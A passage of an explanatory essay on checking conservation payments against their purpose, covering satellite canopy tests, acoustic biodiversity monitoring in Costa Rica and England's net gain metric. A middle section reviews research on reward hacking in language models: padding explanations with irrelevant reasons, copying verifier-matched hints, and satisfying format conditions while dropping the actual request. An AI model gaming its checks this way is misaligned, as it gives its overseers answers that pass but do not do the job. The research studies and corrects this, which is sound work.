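Werden and colleagues attribute the pattern to investors' preference for a standard number that they can compare across countries. Satellites provide one for tree cover, and once a certification scheme accepts it, projects have less reason to pay for anything else. Australia's 20 Million Trees programme limited monitoring to 5% of its funds, which made fieldwork unaffordable and favoured cheap satellite images. The survey cannot prove this explanation, because market-funded organisations may also differ from others in size or in the kind of land they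 restore.

The people who pay for monitoring can narrow a project's purpose to what a satellite measures. Remote sensing does not reliably detect hunting, livestock or the removal of a few valuable trees, and it cannot measure local incomes. Werden and colleagues cite earlier research in which 98% of reforestation organisations publicly described benefits for local communities, but only 38% reported whether communities had received them.

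They also question whether technology is always cheaper. A laser survey of 130 hectares in Indonesia would have cost about $12,100, enough to pay a local technician for 13 to 60 months, depending on the wage. WRI's savings are compatible with this because WRI uses satellite images rather than aircraft and spreads the cost of its model over hundreds of projects.

A small organisation could not easily do the same alone. WRI's guidebook describes the 30-centimetre images needed to detect individual trees on small plots as prohibitively expensive for local organisations, although Meta quotes a funder who says a local group in Kenya can now map forest recovery with a laptop and $10 of cloud computing. A group that disputed WRI's count could recount its trees on the ground, but it would struggle to pay for the images needed to check the model.

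## Experiments on AI trained against imperfect verifiers

The forest-mapping models only judge sites, and nobody rewards them for approving one. Other AI models learn by trying to pass a test, so a gap between the test and its purpose can widen during training. Researchers can watch this happen in an afternoon and, unlike a forest fund, can design the experiment so that they know every right answer. Three studies from 2026 examine what such models learn when the test is flawed. The studies do not involve forests, so their value to a fund depends on how closely a landowner or government resembles a model in training.

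### How a model learns from a checker

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks a language model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that pass more likely. The model writes several answers to one question, for example eight, and the program scores each 1 for passing or 0 for failing. A common method then subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of the eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing answer gets +0.75 and each failing answer gets −0.25. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all eight answers pass, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

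In mathematics, the verifier can compare an answer with a known solution, but in most other fields it can check only a proxy. For example, code may pass every available test and still fail on inputs the tests leave out. The verifier's false acceptance gives this code the same reward as correct code.

### Earlier theory

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when rewarding a proxy does harm. It models a person who values several things and a robot whose instructions mention only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another. If the robot settles on a final state, it will have reduced everything its instructions omit to the minimum.

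Their example is a website whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, varied content and community well-being. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 units of each, or 20 in total. An algorithm that maximises only the first two ends with about 7 units of each and none of the others, or 14 in total. Overall value rises at first, so the algorithm would look helpful in an early review.

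They also proved that the loss can be unlimited if the omitted quantity can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot keep making up for it. Wildlife cannot fall below zero, so this does not apply to it literally, but losing all of it would still be a serious harm. One remedy in the model is to revise the robot's instructions at regular intervals based on what it has done.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise at all. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, or ways of behaving, *π* and *π*′, such that

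*J*proxy(*π*) < *J*proxy(*π*′) and *J*true(*π*) > *J*true(*π*′)

where *J* is the average reward. In other words, switching from *π* to *π*′ improves the score and worsens the outcome.

A robot that can clean three equally valuable rooms can safely be rewarded for the attic and bedroom alone, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe, because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. Leaving rooms out of the reward is harmless here only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single rewarded room.

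Very few proxies pass this test when behaviour can vary freely. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot does each thing. Unless the proxy and the true goal rank all behaviour identically, some small change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. But useful unhackable proxies exist when the robot has a limited list of options. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates both results and corrects the second, which holds only if the options differ in more than one dimension.

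A canopy threshold can't be hacked if an owner can only keep a rainforest or clear it. It becomes hackable once the owner can also plant eucalyptus on natural grassland, because planting turns a fail into a pass while destroying the habitat. Thinning a rainforest from 80% to 25% canopy does not count as hacking under this definition, because both states pass a 20% test. But since the owner passes either way, a timber buyer who offers money for the trees gives the owner a reason to damage the forest.

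*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that normally correlates with the true goal is hackable if optimising it fully leaves the true outcome worse than some reference behaviour would. For a fund, the natural reference is what owners would do without payments. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 plots kept their habitat with the fund and 40 would have kept it without, so by this standard the fund wasted its money but did not make the outcome worse.

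### Explanations padded with irrelevant reasons

Neither theory predicts how often training will find such a gap. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which they could measure that frequency exactly. A set of rules determines whether a program may take an action, such as sending an email, based on ten features, including the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. A language model is given the rules and the decision, and must explain the decision in two to four sentences.

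The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can try them all and find exactly which features forced the decision. It scores the explanation from two numbers. Precision, *P*, is the share of cited features that mattered, and recall, *R*, is the share of a complete reason that the explanation includes. Apart from small penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision, the score is

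2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The team trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against this exact verifier, then repeated the training with seven kinds of degraded verifier. The exact verifier also scored every explanation in the runs with degraded verifiers, but those scores did not affect training. Before training, the model's true score was 0.73.

| Verifier used in training | Its flaw | True score after training |
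|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant reasons if the cited ones settle the decision | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Recall only | Checks for a complete reason and ignores extra ones | 0.69 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.71 |
| Random errors | Misreads whether each feature is cited, 5%, 15% or 30% of the time | 0.82 at 5%, 0.68 and 0.65 at 15%, 0.64 at 30% |
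| Coarse categories | Treats related features as the same | 0.84 and 0.81 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.88 and 0.84 |
| Language model | Uses another AI model to identify the cited features | 0.87 |

The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Citing every feature always passes this check, so the model learned to pad its explanations with features that didn't matter. One late explanation cited eight features, of which three mattered. The verifier gave it a 1, but the explanation's precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true score was 0.55. In the first of the two runs, the verifier's final score was 0.94, while the true score had fallen to 0.67. The explanations did not get longer, so a check on length would have missed the problem.

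The outcome-only verifier failed differently, by passing nearly every explanation. Almost all of them stated the right decision, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

Errors that mostly preserved the ranking of explanations did little harm. A fund can't rely much on this result, because its threshold depends on levels as well as rankings. A map that overestimates every site's canopy cover by ten percentage points still ranks the sites correctly, but under a 20% rule it passes land with 12% cover.

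Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict the damage by testing the verifier on explanations whose quality they already knew. The sufficiency verifier gave the worse of two explanations the higher score about 21% of the time. For verifiers that tend to score too high, the loss was roughly

1.81 × *s* × *u*

where *s* is that error rate and *u* is the share of training steps in which the model learned something. In the first sufficiency run, *u* was 0.55, so the formula gives a loss of 0.21 compared with exact training. The actual loss was 0.20. For verifiers that tend to score too low, the multiplier was only 0.77.

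The team fitted these multipliers to the same runs, and the multipliers did not hold in other runs. In ten further runs with different software and two models, the sufficiency verifier did some harm every time and clear harm in seven, but the loss was only 0.02 to 0.10. Five planned attempts to explain the smaller loss failed. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

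An average score can also hide the padding. On five real sets of access rules, the padding model had the highest average score because citing nearly everything happened to work well there, though the differences between models were too small to be statistically clear.

### When a higher pass rate means fewer correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide accepted answers into correct ones and "hacks", which are false acceptances. Let *p* be the share of all answers that pass and *q* the share of passing answers that are hacks. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*). Correctness falls when

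*p* × (rate of change of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of change of *p*)

The left side is the correctness lost as hacks replace correct answers among the answers that pass, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers pass.

If a model has a 70% pass rate and half of its passing answers are hacks, 35% of its answers are correct. If training then raises the pass rate to 74% and the hacked share of passing answers to 55%, correct answers fall to 33.3% of the total. The higher hacked share lowers correctness by about 0.70 × 0.05, or 3.5 percentage points, while the higher pass rate raises it by about 0.50 × 0.04, or 2 points. If the hacked share had risen to just 52%, correctness would have improved slightly.

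The district with 100 plots changed in the same way once its owners learned the canopy rule: more plots passed, but fewer had habitat.

Moya and colleagues identify two reasons why hacks can crowd out correct answers that earn the same reward. Common hacks contribute more to each update, which can make them more common still. Also, a change that favours correct answers over failing ones may favour hacks even more. In a simulation that began with a two-thirds pass rate, correctness improved throughout when hacks were 10% of passing answers at the start. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

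They also tested a small language model on a puzzle. The model had to replace each of six digits with a two-digit pair from a table, giving a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each question came with a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of training, the pass rate on new questions had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of fully correct answers had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%.

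The team made this dramatic result possible by training the model, before the 20 rounds, on examples that included copying the hint. The experiment therefore shows how quickly training can amplify a shortcut that a model already uses, but provides little evidence about how often models discover one on their own.

The study's finding that training records cannot reveal a verifier's mistakes on their own is more useful to a fund. If a verifier gives the same marks in two versions of a training run, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which half are wrong, the model changes in the same way and the records are identical. No analysis of those records can show which version occurred. Similarly, ten more years of canopy percentages would not show which passing plots have wildlife, but outside knowledge, such as bird surveys in eucalyptus plantations, could.

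Checking some accepted answers against the truth also helps. When the team audited each accepted answer with a probability of one in four, including those that looked unremarkable, and trained against the hacks they found, correctness reached 95.2%. Auditing every accepted answer gave 97.2%, but took an average of 293 audits per run instead of 72.

A fund could do the equivalent by visiting randomly chosen sites that passed the original test. TerraFund's extra field checks would miss a plantation whose trees the AI model and the project both count correctly, though its routine visits might catch it. Inspectors would also have to assess whether the site serves the fund's purpose, since measuring the canopy again would repeat the original test.

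### Meeting an instruction and neglecting the request

In the digit puzzle, the model could not know that the verifier ignored most of its answer. A model can also go wrong when the prompt states the purpose. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that combine a request with a condition, where a program checks only the condition.

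One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. Before training, a model gave definitions but left out the markers, so it failed. After training, it wrote the markers and the four words with no definitions, and passed. Another prompt asked for an explanation of some computer code, using no word more than five times. The trained model answered with only the word "config".

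The team trained three models, two of them both with and without a reasoning step before the answer, for a total of five settings. On average, the models met the conditions of 27% of prompts before training and 45% after. Another AI model rated the quality of their answers from 1 to 10, and the average rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0, with a drop in all five settings. Quality fell by about two points on prompts where training had turned a fail into a pass, and by 1.3 points on prompts the models had passed before training.

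The ratings are themselves a proxy, and the judging model was instructed to consider the conditions as well as the request. Even so, "config" is clearly a poor explanation. The problem also appears outside the team's own training runs, in three pairs of publicly released OLMo 3 models. In each pair, the version with further reinforcement learning met more conditions but gave worse answers than the version before it.

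Yoon and colleagues then tried to reward the missing part. They first added a bonus for answers to which the original model gave a high probability based on the request alone. This bonus was a second proxy, and one model exploited it by producing long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Quality fell from 4.0 to 1.9.

Their final method, CALIF, gives the bonus only within a range. The lower limit is based on how likely the original model's answer was when it had to meet the condition, and the upper limit on how likely its answer was without the condition. Anything above the upper limit earns nothing. The models met the conditions on 35% of prompts and quality stayed at 4.6, so CALIF protected quality by giving up more than half of the improvement on the conditions. A fund that adds a second measurement may face a similar trade-off, in which fewer hectares pass but those that do are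 better.

### Landowners and governments compared with trained models

The comparison between rewards and funding rules predates these experiments. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, because both have to turn a goal into rules that someone can apply.

Landowners adapt far more slowly than models. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' training runs, the model tried 1,200 explanations in about 75 minutes on a laptop. A landowner who plants eucalyptus may wait six or seven years to harvest it. This delay gives a fund time to revise its rules after seeing the results, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. India replaced its first green credit rules before any of the trees could turn five. But the delay helps only if the fund acts on the results, and Chile kept paying for surviving trees for almost four decades.

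Cost also limits what landowners do. An owner has to buy seedlings and give up pasture, whereas a model can write a worthless answer as easily as a good one. In the simulations of Chile, the subsidy changed few owners' decisions. Unlike a trained model, however, an owner may damage a forest for reasons unrelated to the fund, such as selling timber, and a lax test will let that damage pass.

Owners and officials also face laws, neighbours and journalists. A government that turned rainforest into thin woodland while collecting conservation payments would risk a scandal and might lose its donors. These pressures can stop behaviour that a test allows, but only if somebody notices and acts. Chile, for example, gave its officials only two years to prosecute illegal clearing.

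In some ways, people can exploit a flawed test more easily than a model in training can. Training can strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally. One model in Arunkumar and colleagues' replication showed no clear harm from the sufficiency verifier until the team gave it better initial training. A landowner, by contrast, can read the rule and plan around it. Governments can also negotiate the rules or choose a favourable map, whereas the models in these experiments could not choose their verifier.

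In training, an audit leads directly to a change in the model, whereas a landowner changes course only if the expected penalty is large enough. The owner in the earlier example can plant eucalyptus for $40 and collect $100. If the fund audits a quarter of passing plots and cancels payment for those that fail, the owner still expects to receive $75, for a profit of $35. To make planting unprofitable, the fund would also need to impose a fine of more than $140, which many funds could not do to a poor farmer.

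### AI that judges projects and AI that chooses them

An AI model that only judges sites resembles the verifier in these experiments, not the model in training. If its developers train it on fixed labels and then leave it unchanged, it may omit wildlife or misread images, but it does not search for sites that exploit its own mistakes. Site owners may do that, possibly with software. For example, a company with access to the model could test thousands of planting layouts and choose the cheapest one that passes.

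The danger is greater if a fund also uses AI to choose projects and rewards it for those that pass. Suppose 360 candidate sites pass a canopy test, of which 300 are natural forest and 60 are plantations, and the fund can support 100. If it picks sites at random, about 17 will be plantations. If it instead trains an AI to pick them, with a reward for each pass and a small deduction for cost, and the plantations are slightly cheaper, the fully trained AI will choose all 60 plantations and fill the other 40 places with natural forest. False acceptances rise from about 17% to 60% of funded sites, even though the verifier has not changed.

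A fund could unintentionally blur this distinction if it regularly retrained its judging model and kept whichever version approved the most hectares, because it would then be rewarding the judge for leniency. Keeping the judge's training separate from the fund's spending targets would avoid this. The team choosing projects also shouldn't be able to adjust the judge.

A language model can be an adequate verifier. The one in Arunkumar and colleagues' study did no measurable harm, and when tested against the exact verifier, it rarely ranked explanations wrongly. That was a single run on a narrow task, so a fund would need to test its own verifier on sites whose condition it already knew.

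### What these studies leave untested for forests

The experiments trained models of at most 8 billion parameters on access rules, digit puzzles and written instructions. They did not test whether a model rewarded for canopy cover would learn to choose plantations, or how soon. They also did not test whether auditing a quarter of passing sites would correct the choices of a program that selects land. The damage was several times larger in one version of the access-rule experiment than in another, so a fund should not use any of these percentages as a forecast.

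Researchers could test the selection problem on a simulated landscape where they know every site's habitat value. They would train one program to choose sites that pass a canopy test and another to choose sites with habitat, then score both on habitat, as Arunkumar and colleagues did with their exact verifier. They could also vary the audit rate to see how much auditing the first program needed.

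A simulation would not show how real owners respond. To find out, a fund would have to pay similar districts under different tests and survey the wildlife in each, including on land that failed the test. The trial would have to run for several years because a planted canopy takes that long to close.

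## Adding biodiversity measurements to verification

If plantations pass a canopy test, the most direct remedy is to measure wildlife as well. Researchers in Costa Rica did this with sound recorders on land whose owners the government had paid for many years. England instead requires developers to score habitats with a formula. Both methods detect differences that a canopy percentage misses, but they also rely on proxies.

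### Costa Rica's payments

Forest covered half of Costa Rica in 1950 and a quarter by 1995, according to Mongabay's *Listening to forests reveals signs of recovery beyond tree cover* (2026). In 1996 the government set up a programme that pays landowners for the water, carbon storage, biodiversity and scenic beauty their forests provide. It now protects more than 200,000 hectares and pays about $70 per hectare a year.

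Most payments go to owners who conserve forest or let it regrow. Delgado (2025) notes in *Costa Rica Acoustic Monitoring Dataset* that some support timber plantations, often monocultures of exotic species. Barrantes-Madrigal, Retamosa-Izaguirre and colleagues (2024) report that the programme has no specific indicators for biodiversity, although it is one of the four aims.

*Large‐Scale Forest Restoration Accompanied by Biodiversity Recovery* (Delgado, van den Hoogen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wildlife had returned along with the trees. The team, led by Giacomo Delgado of ETH Zürich, left audio recorders at 142 sites on the Nicoya Peninsula for six days each. Faulty equipment and noise ruined the results at 23 sites, leaving 119 sites and 16,658 hours of sound.

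The sites included pasture, mature forest (mostly in protected areas) and land in the programme. The programme land was either natural forest that had regrown on former pasture over roughly 25 to 42 years or single-species plantation, mostly teak, aged 7 to 20 years.

### How software compares the sounds

The software turned the recordings into a similarity score in four steps:

1. It split each minute of sound into 256 narrow bands by pitch. In each band it treated the most common loudness as background noise and added up whatever rose above it. Birdsong therefore scored high and steady rain scored low.
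2. It averaged matching minutes over the six days to get a typical day at each site.
3. It compared two types of land at the same time and pitch, such as 5:15–5:25 a.m. and 3–4 kilohertz (kHz), and calculated how far one set of scores would have to move to match the other. If three plantations scored 2, 4 and 6 and three mature forests scored 5, 7 and 9, the distance would be 3.
4. It converted each distance *x* into a similarity of e^(−0.00001*x*). Identical sound gets 1 and very different sound gets close to 0. A distance of 50,000 gives 0.61.

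The team did this for 880 combinations of time and pitch. They kept only the pitches that animals mainly use and the times of day when land type helped explain how loud a site was.

| Land | Sites | Similarity to mature forest | Similarity to pasture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural regrowth | 39 | 0.539 | 0.429 |
| Plantation | 43 | 0.489 | 0.420 |
| Pasture | 19 | 0.413 | – |

Regrowth sounded the most like mature forest, followed by plantations and then pasture. A canopy test would not detect the difference between regrowth and plantations. Plantations were also quieter throughout the day, which suggests that they had fewer animals.

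The regrowing forests were older than the plantations, so some of the difference may come from age. They were already standing when their owners applied for payment, so part of the recovery happened before any payments. Villalobos, an economist at Salisbury University who was not involved, told Mongabay that the study cannot show what would have happened without payments. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge this, though they cite other research linking the programme to forest regrowth in the region.

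The result also depends on which hours the software includes. When the team used only the dawn chorus, from 5:00 to 6:30 a.m., regrowth sounded more like pasture (0.373) than like mature forest (0.298). The team reasonably argues that dawn alone is too narrow a sample, but a fund that paid based on sound recordings would have to fix the hours in advance so that it couldn't choose the ones that made its projects look best.

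The same scores can produce different summary figures. The published paper describes regrowth as 1.4 times as similar to mature forest as to pasture, an average of separate ratios for each time and pitch. Dividing the two overall averages in the table gives only 1.26. An earlier draft, *Large-scale recovery in Costa Rica's Payment for Ecosystem Service Program*, gave the same average similarity to mature forest but described regrowth as 97.79% more similar to it than to pasture.

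### What the recorders cannot hear

The similarity score does not count species. Delgado and colleagues avoided using sound to estimate the number of species because the two are only weakly linked.

The recorders could not pick up bats, whose calls are too high. Subtracting background noise removed constant cicada calls. The team also excluded everything below 1 kHz, because 68% of the sounds there came from people or domestic animals. But most of the wild mammal calls they identified were between about 0.3 and 1 kHz, so the score leaves out most of them too.

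This is a serious limitation for detecting hunting, which mainly removes large mammals. However, the World Economic Forum (2023) reports an earlier study in which animal and insect sounds carried information about silent species. Using sound to monitor silent species would work where they decline together with noisy ones, but birds might keep singing after hunters have snared most of the mammals on the ground.

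Payment would also give owners a reason to influence the score. An owner could play forest recordings through a loudspeaker, or put the recorder in the best corner of the property. Delgado's team chose the sites and placed the recorders themselves, and no payment depended on the result.

Setting payment rates for types of land would be a safer use of the study, which compares groups of sites and does not test whether six days of sound can reliably classify a single farm. It supports paying more for natural regrowth than for teak monocultures. This would be a useful correction, since Bousfield and Edwards found that Costa Rica's payments can make plantations more profitable than regrowth.

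### England's biodiversity net gain metric

In England, most developers who need planning permission must leave biodiversity at least 10% higher than before, either on the site or elsewhere. The requirement took effect in February 2024. Developers measure biodiversity in units, which the government's metric calculates for existing habitat as

Units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

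Distinctiveness depends on habitat type and is 2, 4, 6 or 8, with rarer and more valuable habitats scoring higher. Land with almost no value for wildlife, such as a car park, scores 0. Condition is 1 (poor), 2 (moderate) or 3 (good). Strategic significance ranges from 1 to 1.15, depending on whether the habitat serves local plans for nature.

Suppose a developer owns 3 hectares of grassland with a strategic significance of 1. Two hectares are intensively managed, with low distinctiveness and poor condition, so they count as 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 units. The third is neutral grassland, a more natural type with medium distinctiveness. It is in moderate condition, so it counts as 1 × 4 × 2 = 8 units. The total is 12 units, and the developer must reach 13.2, which is 10% more.

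The developer builds houses on the 2 poor hectares and improves the third to good condition, raising it to 1 × 4 × 3 = 12 units. The developer could get the missing 1.2 units from another farm by turning 0.12 hectares of poor grassland (2 units per hectare) into good neutral grassland (12 per hectare). Measured in units, biodiversity has risen by 10%, although 2 of the original 3 hectares of grassland are gone.

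The real metric discounts new and improved habitat for delay, difficulty and distance, so the developer would have to do more than in this example. But the example shows how better condition can make up for lost area, which may be fine for plants but bad for a bird that needs a large territory.

### Scores compared with measured wildlife

The best evidence in the metric's favour comes from plants. *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (Marshall, Wade and colleagues, 2024) compared units per hectare with existing wildlife surveys at 24 sites, most of them well-protected nature areas. It used plant data from 1,004 small plots, but bird data from only eight sites and butterfly data from 13.

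Each extra unit was associated with about 1% more plant species in a plot, and plants in higher-scoring habitats tended to be rarer. If the same relationship held for improvements over time, raising the developer's remaining hectare from 8 units to 12 would increase the number of plant species per plot by only about 4%. Marshall and colleagues conclude that a 10% net gain would bring little or no benefit to nature without extra work for particular species.

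They found no significant relationship between units and any measure of birds or butterflies, but with so few sites they could easily have missed a real one, especially for birds.

The scoring rules may explain some of the mismatch. Surveyors mark grassland down for too much nettle or creeping thistle, which farmers dislike but many insects use. A landowner could raise the score by removing plants that pollinators feed on. All cropland gets the lowest condition score, including an experimental wheat field that has had no herbicide since 1968. That field's samples were the only ones in the study with more than one threatened plant species.

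Results for ground-dwelling invertebrates were no better. For *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity*, Duffus, Atkins and colleagues (2025) set traps in 36 parcels of farmland and conservation land in southern England. They counted beetles, spiders, woodlice and similar animals, and identified many of the species from DNA.

Higher-scoring land did not have significantly more individuals or species. The team also found seven nationally scarce species, spread about equally across low- and high-scoring land. The sample was small and limited to grassland and farmland, so a weak relationship may still exist. But a developer could meet the 10% requirement without improving conditions for these animals.

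Duffus and colleagues recommend surveying species alongside the metric. The problem also matters outside England because Singapore, Sweden, India and several other countries have versions of the same metric.

### Plans, delivery and the rules in 2026

A high score before construction also reflects only what the developer has promised to do. *Small sites, big losses* (2026), an analysis by the tree campaign group Bristol Tree Forum, covers 305 development plans with usable figures. Developers planned to raise the total on their own sites from 556 biodiversity units to 561, a gain of 1%. If they aimed for a gain of exactly 10% overall, about nine-tenths of it would have to come from other land.

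These figures cover planned habitat and cannot show whether it will exist. Because the requirement is less than three years old, much of the new habitat would still be immature even if every developer had created it on time. To check whether the habitat exists, ecologists would need to visit a random sample of sites, including the off-site land, several years after construction.

The government changed which developments must use the metric several times in 2026:

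- Since 6 August, developments on sites of 0.2 hectares or less have been exempt, unless they harm a habitat on the national priority list. Temporary developments are exempt on the same condition. An earlier exemption for people building their own homes has ended, as the official guidance *Biodiversity net gain exempt developments* confirms.
- On 28 October, the government announced an exemption for housing on previously developed sites of up to 1.5 hectares.
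- Since 2 November, major infrastructure projects applying for consent have had to deliver at least 10%, according to Defra's *Biodiversity net gain* (2026), guidance from the environment ministry.

About half of the sites in Bristol Tree Forum's analysis would fall under the 0.2-hectare exemption. These sites had only 9% of the habitat units but 18% of the tree canopy, and individual trees do not count as priority habitat. Exempting them therefore looks less important when measured in habitat units than it would in a tree survey.

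The exemption for previously developed land applies regardless of what lives there. RSPB's *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026), a statement from the bird conservation charity, gives the example of Canvey Wick, a former oil refinery that is now home to 3,200 species. RSPB also reports that about 86% of planning applications in the first year claimed an exemption. More than half of all cases used one that lets developers declare their own impact negligible, and the charity alleges widespread abuse.

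A more accurate metric would not help on any of these sites, because developers there do not have to use it. On other sites, councils may still be able to require gains above 10%. An August planning policy discouraged this, but the government later clarified that councils can still adopt more ambitious plans, according to the campaign group Lifescape.

### Averages and minimum standards

A fund that measures several things must decide how to combine the results. Suppose it scores canopy, birdsong and mammals from 0 to 100. It could pass any site with an average of at least 55, or it could require at least 40 on every measure.

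| Site | Canopy | Birdsong | Mammals | Average | Average rule | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected rainforest | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 | Pass | Pass |
| Rainforest emptied by hunters | 95 | 70 | 10 | 58 | Pass | Fail |
| Eucalyptus plantation | 90 | 30 | 10 | 43 | Fail | Fail |
| Natural open woodland | 30 | 85 | 90 | 68 | Pass | Fail |

The plantation fails both rules, though it would have passed a canopy test. But the hunted forest passes the average rule because its dense canopy makes up for the missing mammals. Changing the weights would change how much canopy is needed to offset that loss, but any weighted sum lets a gain in one measure offset some loss in another.

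England multiplies the scores, but this does not prevent these exchanges either. A score of zero makes the total zero, but only land such as car parks gets one. One hectare of the best habitat has 8 × 3 = 24 units, the same as 12 hectares of low-distinctiveness habitat in poor condition, at 2 units each. Marshall and colleagues suggest distinctiveness scores of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and condition scores of 1, 2 and 4. One hectare of the best habitat would then equal 32 hectares of the low-distinctiveness habitat, so the exchange would require more land but still be possible.

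England also has trading rules that limit such exchanges directly. For example, a developer who destroys habitat of medium distinctiveness must replace it with the same broad type, such as grassland with grassland. These rules work like minimum standards and prevent some of the worst trades.

Minimum standards can exclude valuable land, like the open woodland in the table, so a fund needs different minimums for different ecosystems. Each extra test also adds another chance of rejecting a good site by mistake. If each of three tests wrongly fails 10% of good sites, and the errors are independent, about 27% of good sites will fail at least one. A fund could reduce these errors by setting the minimums fairly low and measuring again before it refuses payment.

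Owners would also have no reason to exceed the minimums. It is probably best to set a low minimum on each measure, which owners cannot offset with high scores on other measures, and to pay more for sites that do better.

### The cost of measuring and random field audits

More measurements also cost more, and technology does not always make them cheaper. Werden and colleagues compared two ways of surveying birds at 64 sites in Panama. A year of automatic recording cost $105,028, about 20% more than the $87,588 for expert counts over two seasons. The difference came mostly from equipment and data storage.

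That is about $1,640 per site for recorders and $1,370 for experts. A 3.5-hectare property, the smallest that Delgado's team included, would earn about $245 a year in Costa Rica. A year of recording there at the Panama price would cost nearly as much as the property earns in seven years. Six days of recording with shared equipment should cost much less, but a fund still could not afford detailed surveys everywhere.

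Verifiers can also analyze DNA from soil or water. This can show which species are present but generally not how many animals there are, and the reference libraries for identifying species are incomplete.

Surveying a random sample of properties keeps the cost manageable. Suppose a fund pays $70 a hectare for 5,000 properties of 20 hectares each, or $7 million a year. At the Panama price, expert counts on every property would cost about $6.8 million, almost as much as the payments. Counts on 100 randomly chosen properties would cost $137,000, or 2% of the payments. If 20 of the 100 failed, the fund could estimate that between 12% and 28% of all its properties would fail.

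The sample must come from all passing sites, as in the audits that Moya and colleagues tested, and owners should have to allow visits as a condition of payment. Delgado's team asked owners for consent, as researchers should, but owners with something to hide would probably refuse an audit if they could.

Unannounced visits are most useful for checking hunting and grazing, because an owner with a week's notice could remove snares or move cattle off the land. The owner could not turn a teak plantation into natural forest in that time.

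A small sample would not deter many owners by itself. In the earlier eucalyptus example, auditing one plot in four required a fine of more than $140. If the fund visited only one in 50, the fine would have to exceed $2,900.

But the fund could use what it learned from the sample to change the rules for everyone. If most of the failures were plantations, it could stop paying for plantations. If most were hunted forests near roads, it could send rangers and more inspectors there.

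### Measures not disclosed in advance

A fund could also keep some of its measures secret. Owners who know that the inspector will count only birds may protect birds and neglect everything else. Not knowing what will be measured makes looking after the whole ecosystem their safest choice.

The objection to keeping measures secret is that it is unfair to landowners, who should know what they have to do to get paid. A poor farmer could lose a year's income by failing a test he hadn't been told about. Secrecy could also let officials choose a measure after seeing the results, to favour friends or punish critics. Some landowners would reasonably refuse to join.

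Secrecy would not last long either. Once the fund had refused to pay one owner because the land had too few beetles, the neighbours would soon know that payment depended on beetle numbers.

A lottery would answer most of the objection. The fund could publish five measures and the minimum for each, then draw two at random each year after owners had made their decisions. An owner who neglected one of the five would have a 40% chance of being tested on it in any year, and a 78% chance of being tested on it at least once in three years. Every owner would know all the standards in advance, and a public draw would keep officials from choosing the test. The fund would also pay for only two measurements per audited site instead of five.

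The lottery would still leave out anything not on the published list. To find such gaps, a fund could use undisclosed measures only to evaluate its own rules, without changing that year's payments. For example, if sites that passed every published test had few frogs, the fund could add frogs to the list before the next contracts began.

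## Asking an AI verifier to apply a mandate's purpose

Even a fund that picks its measures by lottery decides each case with tests it wrote beforehand. It could instead give the verifier the whole mandate, including the stated purpose, along with a site's satellite images, species lists and planting records. The verifier would then judge both whether the site passes the threshold and whether it serves the purpose. Experts would cost too much to do this for thousands of small plots, but a language model could read the same documents cheaply. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether anyone should consider a rule's purpose when deciding cases, and researchers have recently begun to test how language models do it.

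### Vehicles in the park

In a 1957 lecture, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases".

On this view, a judge applies the word in core cases and has to ask what the rule is for only in the penumbra. Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* that even the core depends on purpose. His example is a working army truck that some residents want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is as standard a vehicle as any, yet it is doubtful whether the rule forbids it. Fuller thought a noisy car seemed an easy case only because it would have to stay out whether the rule was meant to keep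 the park quiet or to keep walkers safe.

Fuller's other example is closer to a fund's problem. A law fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. One man, waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, dozes while sitting upright. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. The wording covers the first man but not the second, although the law was obviously aimed at people like the second.

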